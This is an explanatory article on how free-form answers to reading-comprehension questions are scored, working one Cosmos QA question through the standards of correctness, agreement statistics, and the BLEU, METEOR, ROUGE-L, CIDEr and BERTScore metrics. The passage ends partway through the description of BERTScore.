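# Scoring free-form answers to reading-comprehension questions: automatic metrics and human plausibility judgments

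## What it means for a free-form answer to be correct

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a text. A reader, human or machine, must give an answer that fits both the passage and the question. The machine version grew out of school tests. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, trace the data-driven form of the task to 1999, when Hirschman and colleagues gathered 600 real questions for third- to sixth-graders.

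How hard a test is to mark depends on the form of its answers. Marking a sentence in the reader's own words takes judgment, unlike marking a letter or a date. A program that marks such sentences usually has little information beyond one or two *reference answers*, which people wrote or approved. It compares the *candidate answer*, the one being marked, with those references and computes a score.

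An item from Cosmos QA, a dataset of questions about personal blog posts, shows where this gets difficult. Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *COSMOS QA*, print a short passage by a blogger whose head hurts. She had such a good time chatting with some "scrap friends" on Saturday night (scrapbooking, presumably) that she forgot to sleep, and she crawled into bed around seven in the morning. What may have happened if she had not chatted with them? Two human answers follow:

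- She would not have gotten up with a headache.
- She would go to bed and sleep better.

Huang and colleagues mark both answers as correct, and few readers would object. The two share only the words "she" and "would", which could begin almost any answer to this question. The multiple-choice version includes a wrong option, "She would have been lonely and stayed up all night", which shares four words with the headache answer ("she", "would", "have" and "up"). Scoring answers by how many words they share with the headache answer would therefore rank this wrong option above the other correct answer.

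### Answer formats

Most reading-comprehension datasets avoid the problem by restricting the answer. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of such datasets, illustrates the answer formats with a one-line passage stating that Einstein was born in 1879. In span selection, the reader marks the string "1879" in the passage. In multiple choice, the reader picks it from a list that also offers 1880. In free-form generation, the reader has to produce the answer unaided, and could write "1879", "in the late 1870s" or "the year was 1879".

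SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, uses span selection. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and highlighted the shortest span that answered each one. Because a passage contains a limited number of spans, a program can check whether the candidate is the same string as a reference, and Rajpurkar and colleagues give ease of evaluation as one benefit of the format. Even here, the check is a little too strict. When the researchers treated one worker's highlight as the candidate and the other workers' as the references, the candidate matched a reference exactly on only 77.0% of the test questions. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one worker chose "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

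Multiple choice is even easier to score, since the score is just the percentage of questions answered correctly. The questions also don't have to depend on the passage's wording. *RACE* (2017), which introduced a dataset of examination questions, argues that restricting answers to spans of the passage may be an unrealistic way to test comprehension.

Choosing the right answer from a list is a different skill from producing one, and a model can choose better than chance by looking only at the options. Huang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, on the Cosmos QA options without the passage or question, and it chose correctly 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a newer benchmark, the ten-option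 exam set MMLU-Pro, where a model that saw only the options reached 41%, compared with 10% for chance.

Free-form generation removes both restrictions, which makes answers harder to mark. To build the NarrativeQA dataset, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, had crowdworkers write questions and answers about plot summaries in their own words, and blocked copying from the summary. (About 44% of the answers were still word-for-word stretches of the summary, mostly because answers were short.) They then collected a second answer to each question and scored one human answer against the other. The human answers scored 57.0 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in words that appear in the same order, and 19.7 on BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words. Some of those pairs must be real disagreements about the story, so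 the missing points are not all due to wording. Still, a score of 19.7 does not show that people fail to understand plot summaries.

### The Cosmos QA dataset

Cosmos QA contains 35,588 questions on about 21,900 passages. Huang and colleagues took the passages from a corpus of blog posts about everyday life and cut them to between 30 and 150 words. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then wrote questions about the causes and effects of events, likely facts about the people in the story, and what would have happened if events had gone differently, as in the headache question. For each question, a worker could write up to two correct answers and three incorrect ones. Three other workers checked every item, and it was kept as an ordinary question only if at least two of them picked the intended answer. The correct choice is "None of the above" in 6.7% of the final questions.

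In Cosmos QA, more than 83% of the correct answers do not appear in the passage. In a sample of 500 questions that Huang and colleagues sorted by hand, 93.8% required common sense as well as reading. Because most answers were not spans of the passage, they made the main task multiple choice. They also ran a version without options, in which GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, wrote its own answers, and they scored these with five automatic metrics and with human judges. Cosmos QA is unusually hard to score automatically because readers infer the right answer, and two readers who infer the same thing have no shared text to copy, so they may word it differently.

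### The set of correct answers

Chandak and colleagues define grading in terms of sets. Let S be the set of all possible responses of finite length, and let A(Q) be the subset of S consisting of all correct answers to the question Q. A model reads Q and writes a response R. Grading R means deciding whether it belongs to A(Q).

If A(Q) has a single member, a program can score an answer by comparing strings. Multiple choice creates this situation artificially. The examiner offers one member of A(Q) among distractors from outside the set and checks only whether the reader chose that member. Span selection comes close, because few stretches of the passage can be in A(Q). In free-form generation, A(Q) is too large to write out. For the headache question, it would include "Her head wouldn't hurt", "She'd have been asleep by midnight" and "She would have felt fine the next day", along with every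 rewording of these.

Reference answers are a small sample, often just one, from A(Q), the set of correct answers. Every metric that compares a candidate with references uses this sample to estimate what else belongs to the set, on the assumption that correct answers resemble one another and incorrect answers do not resemble them. Such a metric can score a correct answer too low because it looks nothing like the references, or an incorrect answer too high because it looks very much like them. More references help with the first error, but collecting them is expensive, and no affordable number is enough for a question with many unrelated good answers.

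In their definition, Chandak and colleagues also explicitly assume that one can determine whether a response is true, so that A(Q) has definite members. This is mostly reasonable for the mathematics and science exams they study, but less so for a question about what a stranger would have done if their Saturday night had gone differently. Someone must choose a standard of correctness before deciding which answers belong to A(Q), and researchers use at least three.

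### Equivalence, truth and plausibility

Equivalence to a reference answer is the standard of correctness closest to what automatic metrics compute. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) defines a candidate as equivalent if it leaves out no relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or superfluous. Equivalence can therefore hold in one direction without holding in the other. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" against the reference "HIV/AIDS", but if the roles were reversed, the shorter answer would omit relevant information. Equivalence also depends on the question and the passage. "Queen Bees" can replace "women" only because the passage reports Tesla's prediction that Queen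 Bees would run the future and uses the phrase as a metaphor for women.

Raters can judge whether an answer is equivalent to the reference without judging whether the reference is right. Under the guidelines in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), raters must set aside their own knowledge, do no research, and decide only whether the proposed answer preserves the core meaning of the reference.

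An answer can also be judged by whether it is true given the passage. The judge reads the passage and decides whether the answer follows from it, with or without a reference. SQuAD relies on this standard, since Rajpurkar and colleagues describe its answers as entailed by the passage. Given a meteorology paragraph in which precipitation falls under gravity, "gravity" is a correct answer to the question of what makes precipitation fall, even if an annotator wrote something else. When the reference is faulty, a false answer may be equivalent to it and a true one may not be. In a hand-checked sample of 192 SQuAD questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues put 6.1% in a category for questions that have no unique answer or whose crowdworker answer they disputed.

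Plausibility is a weaker standard than truth, and it comes in degrees. An answer is plausible if a reader accepts it as likely, given the passage and common sense. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) had people rate answer options from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) without seeing the other options. One question was how Ash would feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but the official answer is not "proud". Across 250 questions from two commonsense datasets, the option people found most plausible differed from the official answer 22.4% of the time. Palta and colleagues found many of the questions where they differed ambiguous or badly worded, so the figure partly reflects poor questions. The Ash question is reasonable,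 but it has several good answers and the format allows only one.

The three standards give different results for one of the incorrect options in the headache item, "She would have done some scrap thing at home". It fails on equivalence because it is completely different from the reference answer about the headache. Its truth given the passage is open at best, since the passage neither entails it nor rules it out. But it is a plausible guess about a woman who has just spent a night with her hobby friends, and a worker who saw it alone might well accept it. Huang and colleagues count it as wrong because their workers had to choose the *most* plausible option, and the option about the headache is more plausible.

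The accepted answers fare no better under strict standards, and only a plausibility standard accepts the answers people actually gave. "She would go to bed and sleep better" leaves out the headache, so under Bulian and colleagues' definition it cannot replace "She would not have gotten up with a headache". A strict judge of equivalence given only one of these answers as a reference would reject the other. Both answers would also fail strict entailment, since the blogger might have woken with a headache anyway.

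Studies often mix the standards. *PEDANTS* (2024) grades candidates against references using a list of rules. One rule covers responses that are correct but missing from the reference list, and applying it requires knowing the truth as well as the reference. For *MOCHA* (2020), Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues took questions from Cosmos QA, among other datasets, and had workers score from 1 to 5 how closely a candidate captured the same information as the reference. Huang and colleagues, who built Cosmos QA, had asked their workers to select plausible answers. A candidate about scrapbooking at home could therefore score 1 in *MOCHA* and count as plausible in Cosmos QA, and both judgments would be correct by their own standards.

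### Measures of overlap, correlation and agreement

*Precision* is the share of the candidate answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, and *recall* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are. SQuAD's version ignores punctuation and articles, and keeps the best score when there are several references. The candidate "monsoon trough" against the reference "movement of the monsoon trough" has precision 2/2 and recall 2/4, so F1 is 0.67. The candidate "rain" against "infrequent rain" also gets 0.67, but Bulian and colleagues cite it as a completely wrong answer to a question about the typical weather of Southern California. For the headache question, with the headache answer as reference, the correct "She would go to bed and sleep better" gets 0.25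 and the incorrect "She would have been lonely and stayed up all night" gets 0.44.

Researchers use correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, to measure how well a metric follows human scores over many answers. *Pearson's r* measures how closely the paired scores lie along a straight line. *Spearman's ρ* is Pearson's r calculated on ranks, so it measures only how similarly the metric and human scores order the answers. *Kendall's τ* compares the answers in pairs. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs that the two sets of scores order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs.

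*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out that correlation is weaker than agreement, because two annotators' scores can correlate perfectly even when one annotator always scores higher. Similarly, a metric that gave every answer half its human score would have r = 1 but would be useless for counting correct answers.

For yes/no verdicts the obvious measure is *observed agreement*, pₒ, the share of items on which two judges give the same label. It flatters judges when one label dominates, since two people who reject nearly everything will coincide most of the time without reading a word. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting pₑ, the agreement one would expect by chance from how often each judge uses each label:

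κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose that annotators A and B each judge 200 candidate answers, most of them bad:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 20 | 20 |
| **A rejects** | 10 | 150 |

The two annotators agree on 170 of 200 answers, so pₒ = 0.85. A accepts 20% of the answers and B accepts 15%, so by chance they would both accept 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of them and both reject 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. That makes pₑ = 0.71 and κ = 0.14 / 0.29, or about 0.48. If each annotator had accepted half of the answers, the same 85% agreement would have given pₑ = 0.50 and κ = 0.70. James discusses this sensitivity, usually called the kappa paradox. It matters for weak models because people reject most of their answers.

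The other coefficients also correct for chance agreement. *Scott's pi* computes it from the two judges' pooled label frequencies, assuming both draw from the same distribution. *Fleiss' kappa* handles more than two judges per item. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) explains that, despite its name, it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be computed when some judgments are missing, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. For the table above, kappa, pi and alpha all round to 0.48.

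Alpha also allows a rough comparison of standards of correctness. Bulian and colleagues report 0.84 for yes/no judgments of equivalence, just above the 0.8 that Krippendorff describes as the customary minimum. Chen and colleagues, whose workers rated closeness to a reference on a five-point scale, report between 0.71 and 0.92 on six datasets, including Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations. Palta and colleagues also used a five-point scale and drew on Social IQa, but they asked about plausibility, and their alpha was 0.46. People seem to agree much more readily on whether an answer matches another than on how likely it is. However, the answers differed too. Many of Chen and colleagues' candidates were either close rewordings of the reference or plain failures by a weak model, which are easy to agree about under any standard.

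## BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr worked through on one question

Huang and colleagues scored GPT-2's answers with five automatic metrics. One of them, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare words. The other four are *overlap metrics*, which compute a score from the words or *n-grams* (runs of n consecutive words) that the candidate and the reference share. Researchers built BLEU and METEOR for machine translation, ROUGE-L for summaries and CIDEr for image captions.

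The headache question shows how they work. Take "She would not have gotten up with a headache" as the reference answer. One candidate is the other human answer, "She would go to bed and sleep better", which is correct. The other candidate, "She would have gotten up with a headache", is the reference without the word "not", so it means the opposite. All four metrics give the wrong answer a much higher score:

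| Metric | "She would go to bed and sleep better" (correct) | "She would have gotten up with a headache" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0 | 0.68 |
| METEOR, 2005 version | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| CIDEr, with invented word frequencies | 0.02 | 0.73 |

The wrong answer is made up, and it is about as hard a case for an overlap metric as anyone could construct. But the arithmetic is the same as for any other answer. (All the calculations ignore capital letters and the final full stop.)

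### BLEU

Human evaluations of a translation system can take weeks or months, which is too slow for developers who change the system every day. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed an automatic substitute, the "bilingual evaluation understudy". A program compares the machine's translation with one or more professional translations of the same sentence, on the principle that a closer match is a better translation.

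BLEU starts from precision, which is easy to inflate. The candidate "the the the the the the the" has a precision of 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat", because every word in it occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore *clips* the counts, so that a word counts at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

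The program then repeats the count for runs of two, three and four words. Papineni and colleagues took matching single words as a sign that a translation has the right content, and longer matches as a sign that it is fluent. The counts for the headache question are:

| n-gram length | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/8 | 8/8 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 0/6 | 4/6 |
| 4 | 0/5 | 3/5 |

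The correct answer shares only "she", "would" and the bigram "she would" with the reference. Every word of the wrong answer occurs in the reference. Leaving out "not" affects only the n-grams containing "would have", which are one bigram, two trigrams and two 4-grams.

BLEU-4 combines the four precisions, p₁ to p₄, by taking their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. Papineni and colleagues preferred this to an ordinary average because precision falls roughly exponentially as n-grams get longer. BLEU-1 uses only p₁.

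Precision has a second weakness, which is that very short candidates do well. The two-word candidate "of the" would have perfect precision against any reference that contains that phrase. The usual remedy is to measure recall too, but Papineni and colleagues decided against it because BLEU allows several references at once. If three translators write "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate with the highest recall over all their words is "I always invariably perpetually do". BLEU instead multiplies the score by a *brevity penalty*, BP, which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

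BP = 1 if c > r, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Both candidates have eight words and the reference has nine, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/8) = 0.88. For the wrong answer, the fourth root of 1 × 0.857 × 0.667 × 0.6 is 0.765, and multiplying by the penalty gives a BLEU-4 of 0.68. For the correct answer, two of the four precisions are zero, so BLEU-4 is zero. Its BLEU-1 is 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22.

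### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, thought that BLEU's brevity penalty was a poor substitute for recall. They also objected to its geometric mean, because a single zero precision makes the whole score zero, which can make BLEU meaningless for individual sentences. Their metric matches individual words instead of long n-grams, gives recall most of the weight, and checks word order separately.

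The program first pairs identical words. It then pairs leftover words that share a stem, such as "computers" and "computer". Finally, it pairs any remaining words that WordNet, a lexical database of English, lists as synonyms. Each word can be paired only once. When several pairings match the same number of words, the program picks the one that keeps the words closest to the same order.

Precision P is then the share of the candidate's words that have a partner, and recall R is the same share for the reference. METEOR combines them in a weighted harmonic mean:

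Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

To check word order, the program groups the paired words into *chunks*. A chunk is a stretch of words that are next to each other, in the same order, in both sentences. The more fragmented the match, the larger the penalty, up to a maximum of one half:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / paired words)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

The correct answer has two paired words, "she" and "would", so P = 2/8, R = 2/9 and Fmean = 0.225. The two words form one chunk, which makes the penalty 0.5 × (1/2)³ = 0.06 and the score 0.21. All eight words of the wrong answer are paired, so P = 1, R = 8/9 and Fmean = 0.899. They form two chunks, "she would" and "have gotten up with a headache", which makes the penalty 0.5 × (2/8)³ = 0.008 and the score 0.89. The order check is the only part of METEOR affected by the gap left by "not", and it lowers the wrong answer's score by less than 0.01.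 Most of the lost score comes from recall, since one of the reference's nine words is unpaired.

The synonym stage is METEOR's main advantage over BLEU for answers in different words, but it helps little here because no dictionary lists "sleep better" as a synonym of "not have a headache". It could even match unrelated words. "Go" and "get" are synonyms in the sense of "become", as in "go mad" and "get mad", so a program that traces "gotten" back to "get" could pair it with the "go" of "go to bed". The correct answer would then have three paired words and score 0.29 instead of 0.21, although the extra match has nothing to do with why it is correct.

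### ROUGE-L

ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries. Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004) because judging summaries by hand takes so much work. Even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly competition for summarisation systems, would take more than 3,000 hours. The L in ROUGE-L stands for the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

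Lin's example takes "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares the subsequence "police the gunman", three words out of four, and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" shares only "the gunman" and scores 0.5. ROUGE-L therefore gives some protection against reversed roles, but it is not always reliable because it counts only one shared subsequence. "The gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, although it contains both "the gunman" and "police killed".

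For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words, the formulas are:

R = LCS / m

P = LCS / n

F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

β sets how much more recall counts than precision. With β = 1 the result is the ordinary F1, and with a very large β only recall matters. Summary evaluations at the conference used recall alone, which suits summaries because they have a length limit. Recall alone would be a bad choice for answers without a length limit, since a candidate could contain the whole reference, add three false sentences and still score 1.

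The longest common subsequence of the correct answer and the reference is "she would", so recall is 2/9, precision is 2/8 and F1 is 4/17, or 0.24. (SQuAD's word-overlap F1 is 0.25 for the same pair only because it leaves out the article "a".) All eight words of the wrong answer appear in the same order in the reference, so recall is 8/9, precision is 1 and F1 is 16/17, or 0.94. Any answer made by dropping one word from the reference has perfect precision under ROUGE-L.

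### CIDEr

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L treat all words alike, so matching "would" counts as much as matching "headache". CIDEr gives words different weights. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed it for image captions, to measure how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe the picture. This is slightly different from measuring quality, and they noted that the caption people like best is often not the most typical one. To measure this consensus, they collected 50 descriptions of each image.

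CIDEr's weights come from *TF-IDF*, a method from information retrieval. The term frequency, TF, is how often an n-gram occurs in the sentence, divided by the number of n-grams there. The inverse document frequency, IDF, is the logarithm of the number of images in the dataset divided by the number of images whose references contain the n-gram:

weight = TF × log(number of images / number of images with this n-gram)

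In question answering, questions take the place of images, so an n-gram that occurs in the reference answers for every question has a weight of log 1, which is zero.

CIDEr turns each sentence into a vector, a list with one weight for each n-gram. It compares the candidate's vector with a reference's by their *cosine*, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if the sentences share no weighted n-grams. If there are several references, it averages the cosines. It does this separately for n-grams of one, two, three and four words, then averages the four results.

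This example assumes that each common word in the three sentences ("she", "would", "not", "and" and so on) occurs in the references to a quarter of all questions, and that "gotten", "headache", "bed", "sleep" and "better" each occur in one in a hundred. TF can be ignored because it cancels out when no word repeats, so a common word weighs log 4 = 1.39 and a rare one log 100 = 4.61. The numerator of the cosine formula squares these weights, so "she" and "would" add 1.9 each, while a match on "headache" would add 21.2.

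If all words were weighted equally, the single-word cosine between the correct answer and the reference would be 0.24. With the TF-IDF weights it is 0.06, because the two shared words have low weights and the three rare words in the answer, "bed", "sleep" and "better", have no match in the reference. If "she would" occurs for one question in ten and every other word pair for one in a hundred, the cosine for word pairs is 0.04. The cosines for runs of three and four words are zero, and the average of all four cosines is 0.02.

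For the wrong answer, the four cosines are 0.98, 0.78, 0.62 and 0.55, assuming all the longer runs are equally rare, and they average 0.73. The single-word cosine would be 0.94 if all words counted equally, but the IDF weights raise it to 0.98 because the missing word, "not", is common and so gets a low weight. Giving common words low weights makes sense for captions, which mostly name the things in a picture. Vedantam and colleagues found that CIDEr matched human judgments of consensus much less well without the IDF weights. In an answer to a question, however, leaving out "not" can reverse the meaning.

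An answer's CIDEr score depends on the other questions in the collection, because they affect the n-gram weights. In a test set about illness, half of all questions might have "headache" in their references, and the word's weight would fall from 4.61 to log 2 = 0.69, half the weight of "she" in the example above. With a single question in the collection, every n-gram in the references has a weight of log 1 = 0, which leaves nothing to compare. CIDEr therefore cannot score one answer in isolation unless the word frequencies come from another source.

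CIDEr also has two versions with different scales. Vedantam and colleagues proposed the second, CIDEr-D, to stop systems from raising their scores by repeating high-confidence words. It clips repeated n-grams as BLEU does, reduces the score when the candidate and reference differ in length, and omits the stemming that the original applies to all words. It also multiplies the result by 10 to bring typical scores closer to those of other metrics, so the maximum is 10 for CIDEr-D and 1 for CIDEr. Huang and colleagues report CIDEr scores of 0.05 for GPT-2 as released and 0.17 for GPT-2 after further training on Cosmos QA, but they don't say which version they used, so the 0.17 could be 17% of the maximum or less than 2%.

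### From translations and captions to short answers

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test set, not single sentences. They added up the matches over about 500 sentences and only then calculated the precisions and the brevity penalty. They acknowledged that scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgments. For example, if all the references happen to contain "economy of East Asia", a fluent translation with "East Asian economy" loses many of its longer matches. They expected such accidents to cancel out over a test set and a precision of zero to be extremely rare.

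Neither expectation holds for one short answer. The correct answers in the Cosmos QA test set average 9.7 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so each has about seven four-token runs, and different wording near the middle can break most of them. After training, GPT-2 answered the headache question with "She would have gotten up early and spend the night in bed", which Huang and colleagues mark as correct. It shares five words with the reference, including the run "have gotten up", but no four-token run, so its unsmoothed BLEU-4 is 0.

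Papineni and colleagues pooled the counts, which gives a different result from averaging the scores of individual answers. If the two candidates for the headache question made up a whole test set, the pooled precisions would be 10/16, 7/14, 4/12 and 3/10, and BLEU-4 would be 0.37. The average of the two scores, 0 and 0.68, is 0.34. The gap can be much wider with hundreds of short answers, many of which score zero.

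The usual way to avoid zeros is *smoothing*, which replaces a count of zero with something small. There are many methods, and Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared them. NLTK, a Python library for language processing, implements their methods. The choice matters a great deal for an answer with few matches. For "She would go to bed and sleep better", three common methods have these effects:

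| Smoothing method | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Replace each zero count with 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Replace the first zero with 1/2 and the next with 1/4 | 0.10 |
| Add 1 to the matches and to the total for runs of two or more words | 0.17 |

The wrong answer has no zero counts, so the first two smoothing methods leave it at 0.68, and adding 1 raises it to 0.71. Smoothing gives the correct answer a score above zero, but the size of that score depends mostly on the method used, because smoothing adds no further evidence that the answer resembles the reference.

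One-word answers, which are common in datasets with short factual answers, can score poorly even when they are exactly right. Suppose the reference and the candidate are both "gravity". ROUGE-L gives 1. BLEU-4 has no two-word or longer sequences to count, so a program must either return zero or leave those lengths out. In METEOR's 2005 formula, the one matched word forms one chunk, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5 and the answer scores 0.5. CIDEr's single-word cosine is 1 (provided the word has some weight), but if the program counts the three missing lengths as zero, the average is 0.25. Many one-word answers in a dataset therefore lower the maximum score any model can get on METEOR, and also on BLEU-4 and CIDEr if missing lengths count as zero.

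The number of references also falls in the move to question answering. Papineni and colleagues scored the same human translator at 0.3468 with four references and 0.2571 with two, and warned against even rough comparisons between evaluations with different numbers. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, measured the effect for image captions. They collected one extra human caption for each test image and scored it as if a machine had written it, first against five other human captions and then, for a random 5,000 of the images, against 40:

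| Metric | 5 references | 40 references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.217 | 0.471 |
| METEOR | 0.252 | 0.335 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.484 | 0.626 |
| CIDEr-D | 0.854 | 0.910 |

People wrote the captions for both columns in the same way, so BLEU-4 rises from 0.217 to 0.471 almost entirely because there are more references to match. CIDEr-D changes least because it averages over the references, and an extra reference is as likely to lower the average as to raise it.

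For Cosmos QA, Huang and colleagues compared each generated answer with a single reference, the human answer that serves as the correct choice in the multiple-choice version. When a worker had written two correct answers to a question, the researchers made a separate item for each. A model's answer to the headache question is therefore scored against only one of the dataset's two correct answers, either the headache or going to bed.

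### Choices that change the reported number

A name like "BLEU" covers many slightly different calculations. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, examined how much the differences matter in machine translation. Post took one system's output for each of twelve language pairs and changed only how the text was prepared, mainly the *tokenisation*, the rules for splitting text into words and punctuation marks. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the same German-to-English output scored 31.2 with a common tokeniser and 33.0 with the official script of the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Ignoring capital letters raised the official figure to 34.2. Over the twelve pairs, the gap between tokenisations averaged about one point and reached 1.8, which is more than many papers report as an improvement.

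Papers often leave these settings out. Post tried to work out which settings seven well-known translation papers had used and could not be sure for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. Post also reports once running the references through the wrong preparation step, which shifted scores by half a point. To address the problem, Post proposed a program called SacreBLEU, which takes ordinary text and does its own tokenisation. It also prints a line for authors to copy into their papers, recording the number of references, the smoothing method, how capitals were treated and the version.

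Tokenisation can matter more for a single short answer than for a test set. The candidate "She wouldn't have gotten up with a headache" is the reference with "would not" contracted. If a program splits text only at spaces, "wouldn't" is one word with no match, and BLEU-4 is 0.62. If it splits "wouldn't" into "would" and "n't", "would" matches and BLEU-4 is 0.66. Both scores are lower than the 0.68 for the answer that leaves out "not".

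ROUGE has similar problems. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for generating the sentences in which scientific papers cite one another, reports that ROUGE-L rose by about three points when its developers replaced one ROUGE package with another, with no change to the texts. One package reduced words to their stems by default and the other did not. On the headache question, "She would not get headaches" has a ROUGE-L of 0.43 without stemming, because "headaches" does not match "headache", and 0.57 with it. *Macquarie University at BioASQ 6b* (2018), a paper by a team in a biomedical question-answering competition, reports that two Python versions of ROUGE gave lower scores than the original program, and advises researchers always to name the implementation.

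Researchers also use different values of β in ROUGE-L. Chen, Fang and colleagues use 1.2, which favours recall slightly, and the appendix to *CIDEr* gives 2 as the usual value. The choice makes little difference when the candidate and the reference are about equally long. The correct answer to the headache question has a ROUGE-L of 0.24 with β = 1, 0.23 with β = 1.2 and 0.22 with recall alone. The score changes more with β when the candidate is much longer or shorter than the reference.

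METEOR changed when its developers tuned it. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, replaced the fixed numbers in the formulas with three adjustable ones:

Fmean = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

Penalty = γ × (chunks / paired words)^β

The 2005 version of METEOR corresponds to α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5, where β is unrelated to the β in ROUGE-L. Lavie and Agarwal searched for the values that best matched human ratings of translations. For the sum of two ratings, one for preserving meaning and one for fluency, they found α = 0.81, β = 0.83 and γ = 0.28. These values lower the correct answer's score on the headache question from 0.21 to 0.19 and the wrong answer's from 0.89 to 0.83. A later version, which Chen, Fang and colleagues describe, also pairs phrases that paraphrase each other. "METEOR" reported without a version could mean any of these, and developers chose the settings for all of them to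 suit translations.

The metrics combine multiple references in different ways. BLEU pools them, so a candidate can match some words in one reference and some in another. METEOR takes the best score over the references, and CIDEr takes the average. ROUGE-L officially takes the best score too, but Lin's program uses jackknifing, which leaves out each reference in turn, finds the best score among the rest, and averages the results. Lin introduced this to make scores for human and machine summaries comparable, since a human summary can't be scored against itself and so has one fewer reference.

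The trained GPT-2's answer, "She would have gotten up early and spend the night in bed", shows how much the method of combining references can matter. Its ROUGE-L is 0.48 against the headache answer and 0.30 against the answer about going to bed, so taking the best score gives 0.48 and averaging gives 0.39. Jackknifing also gives the average here, because leaving out one of two references leaves only one to score against. For BLEU's single-word precision, 5 of the candidate's 12 words match one reference and 4 match the other, but 7 match when the references are pooled. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, points out that many newer metrics have no clear rule for handling several references, and warns that such settings can inflate scores or make comparisons incorrect.

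Huang and colleagues report a BLEU score of 10.7 for GPT-2 as released and 21.0 after training on Cosmos QA. They do not give the n-gram length, the smoothing method or the software. Both scores are close to the corresponding ROUGE-L scores, 13.9 and 22.1, which is more typical of BLEU-1 or heavy smoothing than of plain BLEU-4, though this is a guess. The two models can be compared without knowing which BLEU variant was used, as long as the same program scored both, but comparisons with other papers depend on it. For example, if 21.0 were a BLEU-4 score, it would be higher than the 19.7 that human answers to NarrativeQA questions scored against other human answers, and the answers of a 117-million-parameter model would appear to match human wording more closely than human answers match each other.

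## BERTScore and the difference between related and equivalent words

The four overlap metrics give credit only for identical words, except that METEOR also accepts shared stems and synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the sentence about imported cars means the same as the reference. BERTScore, the fifth metric that Huang and colleagues used, gives partial credit for matching different words, such as "imported" with "foreign" or "consumers" with "people", depending on how similarly a language model represents them.

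### Contextual word vectors

A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers. BERT's developers trained it by hiding words in a large body of text and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. Words that fit the same gaps, such as "foreign" and "imported" in "They only buy ___ cars", tend to get similar vectors.

Earlier methods gave each word one fixed vector. BERT and its successors compute a new vector for each occurrence from the whole sentence, so "bank" has different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". These are *contextual* vectors. (The models also split rare words into pieces with a vector each, but the examples below use whole words.)

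A model that learns from gaps gives "domestic" and "imported" similar vectors because both fit the gap in the sentence about cars. Words with similar vectors are *related*, meaning that they occur in similar contexts. Two words are *equivalent* if one can replace the other without changing the sentence's meaning. Synonyms are both related and equivalent, while opposites are only related, as are Monday and Tuesday, or 1879 and 1880.

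### The calculation

BERTScore compares a reference with a candidate in four steps:

1. The language model reads each answer separately and produces a vector for every word.
2. The program computes the cosine between every word in the reference and every word in the candidate.
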